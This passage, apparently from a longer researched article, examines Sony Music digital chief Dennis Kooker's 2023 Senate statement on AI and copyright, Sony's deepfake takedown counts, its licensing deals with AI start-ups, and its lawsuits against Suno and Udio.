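AI affected several parts of Kooker's division. Start-ups with ideas for AI music products needed licences, as streaming companies had. Deepfakes, recordings that use AI to imitate an artist's voice without permission, resembled the piracy that his legal staff already fought. They also appeared on streaming platforms, the kind of company his partner team worked with. In his 2023 Senate statement, Kooker wrote that his team oversaw all digital licensing and drove strategy in "all areas of new technology".

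Sony nevertheless hired someone else to coordinate its AI work. In June 2023 it appointed Geoff Taylor executive vice president for artificial intelligence, based in London. Taylor had run the BPI, the British record industry's trade body, from 2007 to 2022, and had earlier been general counsel of IFPI. According to a staff memo from Kelleher, the chief operating officer, quoted in Music Week's *Former BPI boss Geoff Taylor to head up AI business opportunities*, Taylor would report to Kelleher and "help coordinate the work of every part of the business that touches AI", working closely with Kooker's division and the company's lawyers.

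So Taylor coordinated AI work across the company, while Kooker's division continued to make deals with digital services. The memo did not put either man under the other.

Taylor had spent 15 years lobbying for record companies, so he was an obvious choice to address a parliament or a Senate forum. No source states why Kooker went to Washington instead. Kooker thanked the senators for inviting him, but they may have asked for him by name or Sony may have put him forward. He worked in New York, had testified in two federal rate cases and could describe licensing from experience, any of which may have been a reason to choose him.

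### The Senate statement

On November 29, 2023, Kooker took part in a forum on copyright and transparency, one of a series of AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held that year. Kooker wrote his statement for the forum to persuade Congress to support Sony's position and, unlike his royalty testimony, did not give it under oath.

Kooker's main evidence that Sony would license unfamiliar technology was Spotify. When Spotify first approached Sony, more than 15 years earlier, Sony sold discs and downloads. Spotify planned to offer free music to attract people who would later pay a monthly fee, without selling them songs. Kooker called this "incredibly disruptive to our existing business model", but Sony licensed it and went on to license hundreds of other companies. He concluded that strong copyright does not hold back innovation, and that Sony did not want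 to stifle innovation "as long as the business model works".

The Spotify example is good evidence that record companies don't refuse everything new, but it is a weaker guide to AI. Spotify needed a direct licence, but a developer that believes training is fair use has much less reason to negotiate. Spotify also pays to play Sony's recordings, whereas a music generator makes new tracks that may compete with them.

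Kooker thought this competition had already begun. He wrote that streaming services received about 100,000 new recordings a day, many of them made with AI, and that these reduced what human artists earned.

The formula in Spotify's leaked contract shows how that could happen. The service in the earlier example pays out $6 million a month, of which Sony earns $1.5 million for 25% of the streams. If AI tracks add five streams to every hundred and the service's revenue stays the same, Sony's share falls to 23.8% and its payment to about $1.43 million, even if people play its recordings as often as before. But a track that nobody plays doesn't reduce Sony's payment under this formula, and Kooker gave no figure for how often people listened to AI music.

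He was more hopeful about companies that wanted to work with Sony. He reported roughly 200 "active conversations" about AI with start-ups and established companies. These covered tools for making or marketing music, tools for finding unauthorised copies, and entirely new products. A few might lead Sony to invest. He did not say how many had produced a contract.

### The album experiment

Kooker described one AI project in detail without naming it. A team working for artists "known for their cutting-edge experimentation" had asked Sony about using generative AI to reissue and remix an older album. Sony was already talking to a start-up that wanted to work with copyright owners.

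The partners trained the visual model on the album's artwork, with the artists' approval, and built the audio part from excerpts of the music. Fans could type prompts to change the images while they listened, and rearrange the audio into their own remix. They could download the images and 30-second clips, and Sony planned to sell longer versions later. Kooker called it "a very expensive experiment" that might not become a business.

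The project was almost certainly the generative AI project Sony had recently announced with the electronic group The Orb, the guitarist David Gilmour, Sony's catalogue label Legacy Recordings and the Chicago start-up Vermillio. Music Business Worldwide made this connection in its report on the statement, *Sony Music has issued nearly 10,000 deepfake takedowns*. The outlet's later article, *Sony Music, DNS Capital lead $16m Series A funding round*, says fans could remix the album and create artwork, which fits Kooker's description. The album's title, *Metallic Spheres In Colour*, appears in a less authoritative source, The Day After AI's *Vermillio Lands $16M to Guard Artists with AI Tools*.

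Kooker cited the project as proof that AI can be trained with permission and payment. It was an easy case, because the artists had proposed it and the material came from a single album. Suno, a service that turns written prompts into songs, has said it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Licensing that much music would require finding and paying a vast number of copyright owners.

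### What he asked Congress to do

Kooker made five requests:

1. Developers should need the owner's consent to build products with music, and should give credit and compensation.
2. Congress should establish that copying music to train AI models is not in itself fair use, and government agencies should presume the same.
3. Nobody should clone an artist's voice or likeness without the artist's express permission, and federal law should protect both.
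4. AI companies should keep accurate records of the works they copy for training.
5. Listeners should be able to tell whether a human being or a machine made a piece of music.

The request for records resembles the usage reports and audits that Sony demanded from streaming services. A record company that does not know which recordings a developer copied can't easily sue or work out a price. Kooker wrote that technology companies had told the government such record-keeping was impossible or too burdensome. He thought it "trivially simple" for companies able to build models with billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Storing a list of files probably is simple, but some forms of payment would also require working out how much each recording contributed to a particular new song. That is much harder, and he did not say how to do it.

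His position on fair use was not quite consistent. He listed among Sony's principles that training is not fair use when the model's purpose is to make new music that competes in the market. But his request to Congress covered any copying of music for training, whatever the model's purpose, such as training a model only to identify songs.

American judges weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Kooker put most weight on the market effect. AI developers usually rely on the purpose of the copying, arguing that a model is trained on many works to learn general patterns and then makes something new, so the copying is not meant to offer the originals to the public.

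Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training language models on copyrighted material was fair use. According to Music Business Worldwide's report on Kooker's statement, Stability AI made a similar argument, and Ed Newton-Rex, one of its executives, resigned over it. The outlet thought Kooker's complaint about a "very distorted view of copyright" might also refer to Google's filing. Google's YouTube had just launched an experiment that let creators use AI versions of well-known singers' voices. Artists from Universal and Warner took part, but none from Sony.

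Copyright does not fully cover voices, which is why Kooker wanted a separate law. Copyright in a recording protects the recorded sounds, so a new song in an imitated voice may contain no copied recording. Artists can turn to the right of publicity, which limits commercial use of a person's identity, but it differs from state to state. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music digital chief asks Congress to close "legal loopholes"* (2023) reported that nobody was sure how those laws applied to voice clones. Kooker said platforms used the gaps as an excuse to delay or refuse removals. He praised the draft NO FAKES Act, a bill from four senators that would give people a federal right over copies of their voice and appearance.

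### Counting deepfakes

Sony has published three running totals of its takedown requests:

| Date | Requests so far | Where the figure appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Close to 10,000 | Kooker's Senate statement |
| March 2025 | More than 75,000 | Sony's submission to the UK government |
| March 2026 | More than 135,000 | Kooker's remarks in London |

The total grew more than thirteenfold in under two and a half years, but most of the acceleration came early. Sony added about 65,000 requests between the first two figures, or just over 4,000 a month, and about 60,000 in the following year, or 5,000 a month.

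All three figures are Sony's own counts of its removal requests to platforms. Music Week's *Sony Music reveals it has taken down more than 75,000 generative AI* describes requests, although its headline suggests that the tracks had been removed. Sony has not published how many tracks platforms removed.

The totals do not measure how many deepfakes exist either. In 2023 Kooker counted requests about deepfakes that Sony's artists had asked it to remove, which would leave out any the artists missed or ignored. In 2026 Sony thought the 135,000 tracks were a fraction of those uploaded, according to Music Business Worldwide. Better searching could also raise the number of requests without any increase in fakes. And if Sony makes a separate request to each platform, one song could be counted several times.

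Kooker announced at the IFPI launch in London that Sony Music had requested takedowns of more than 135,000 deepfakes, whose targets included Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles. He called deepfakes "demand-driven" because the worst of them appear while an artist is promoting new music and fans are searching for it. He said they could damage a release campaign or the artist's reputation, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*.

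He also repeated his 2023 request that AI music be labeled, this time calling for a worldwide standard. His example was the French streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect and label AI tracks. "Is it perfect? I'm sure it's not," Kooker said, but he liked its openness.

Deepfakes are probably a small part of the AI music on streaming services. Deezer reported in July 2026 that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. All of Sony's requests since it began counting equal about a day and a half of those deliveries. Most of these tracks presumably imitate no particular artist, so a voice law would do little about them. Labeling AI tracks and a ruling on training might do more.

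### Licences

Since the Senate forum, Kooker has appeared most often in connection with Sony's agreements with AI companies. In March 2025, Sony and the investment firm DNS Capital led a $16 million funding round for Vermillio, Sony's partner on the album project. Axios' *Sony Music backs AI rights startup Vermillio* (2025) called it Sony Music's first investment in AI licensing. Vermillio's software searches the internet for uses of a client's work, voice or image. It can send takedown requests automatically and handle payments for licensed uses. In the announcement on Business Wire, Kooker said that consent, attribution and compensation were "foundational" to making money from AI.

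In November 2025 Klay, a Los Angeles start-up, signed separate licensing deals with all three majors and their publishing companies. It was developing an interactive listening service, using a music-generating model that it said it had trained entirely on licensed music. Kooker welcomed the deal on Sony's behalf as "a beginning" in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*. Thomas Hesse, Kooker's former boss and predecessor as president of the division, is one of Klay's founders and handles its content and commercial business.

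### Lawsuits and legislation

Other people have been more visible than Kooker in Sony's disputes with AI companies. In May 2024 the company warned 700 AI developers and streaming platforms not to train on its music without permission, as Carman and Shaw (2024) reported in *Sony lays down the gauntlet on AI*. A month later the three major labels sued Suno and its competitor Udio. Universal and Warner have since settled with Udio, and Warner has settled with Suno. Sony is the only major label without a licensing deal with either company.

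Sony has instead expanded the litigation. It sued Udio again in July 2026 over more than 30,000 recordings. In September it joined Universal in a second suit against Suno over 60,202 recordings, compared with 560 in the first. The record companies argue that Suno trained its newer v6 models indirectly on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

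Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube and pleads fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It has asked the court to pause the second case until the judge decides fair use in the first. That decision could also settle whether a developer can be faulted for "market dilution", the harm AI tracks do through their volume even when none of them copies a particular song. Kooker made a similar argument to the senators. The deadline for the motions that could decide the first case is June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling may not come for a long time.

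The Udio case may produce useful evidence sooner. On December 1, 2026, a New York judge ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its logs of user prompts and the resulting outputs by December 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs could show how often people asked for something close to an existing artist.

American courts have not agreed on whether AI training in general is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books, although one of them, Vince Chhabria, thought that market dilution could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters's summaries to train a competing search tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense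 over AI training* (2026) noted that the RIAA had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. The ruling helps Sony because Ross competed with the owner of the works it copied, as Kooker says music generators do. But Ross's product searched for legal material and did not generate songs, and the court announced the result while its opinion was still under seal.

Sponsors of the NO FAKES Act reintroduced it in April 2025, and in July 2026 it was still before the judiciary committees of both chambers of Congress, according to *The Next Music Asset* (Fohrman and Mestel, 2026). In September Sony joined ARIAM, an alliance of media companies that works on AI policy. Kelleher spoke for Sony on that occasion, according to *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (The News International, 2026).

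### Whose consent

A musicians' union has also complained that record companies' AI deals leave performers without a say, and The Line of Best Fit reported in 2026 that a global coalition was demanding consent in such agreements.

Kooker's Senate statement does not settle whose consent is needed. He insisted that only the artist can permit a voice clone. For other products built with music, he first asked for the consent "of the owner", usually the record company. Elsewhere he wrote of consent, credit and compensation for "the artists and rightsholders". The Orb and Gilmour had agreed to their project, but when Kooker welcomed the Klay deal he mentioned only licences from rightsholders. If only the owner's consent is needed, Sony could license a singer's recordings for training without asking her, unless her contract gave her a veto.
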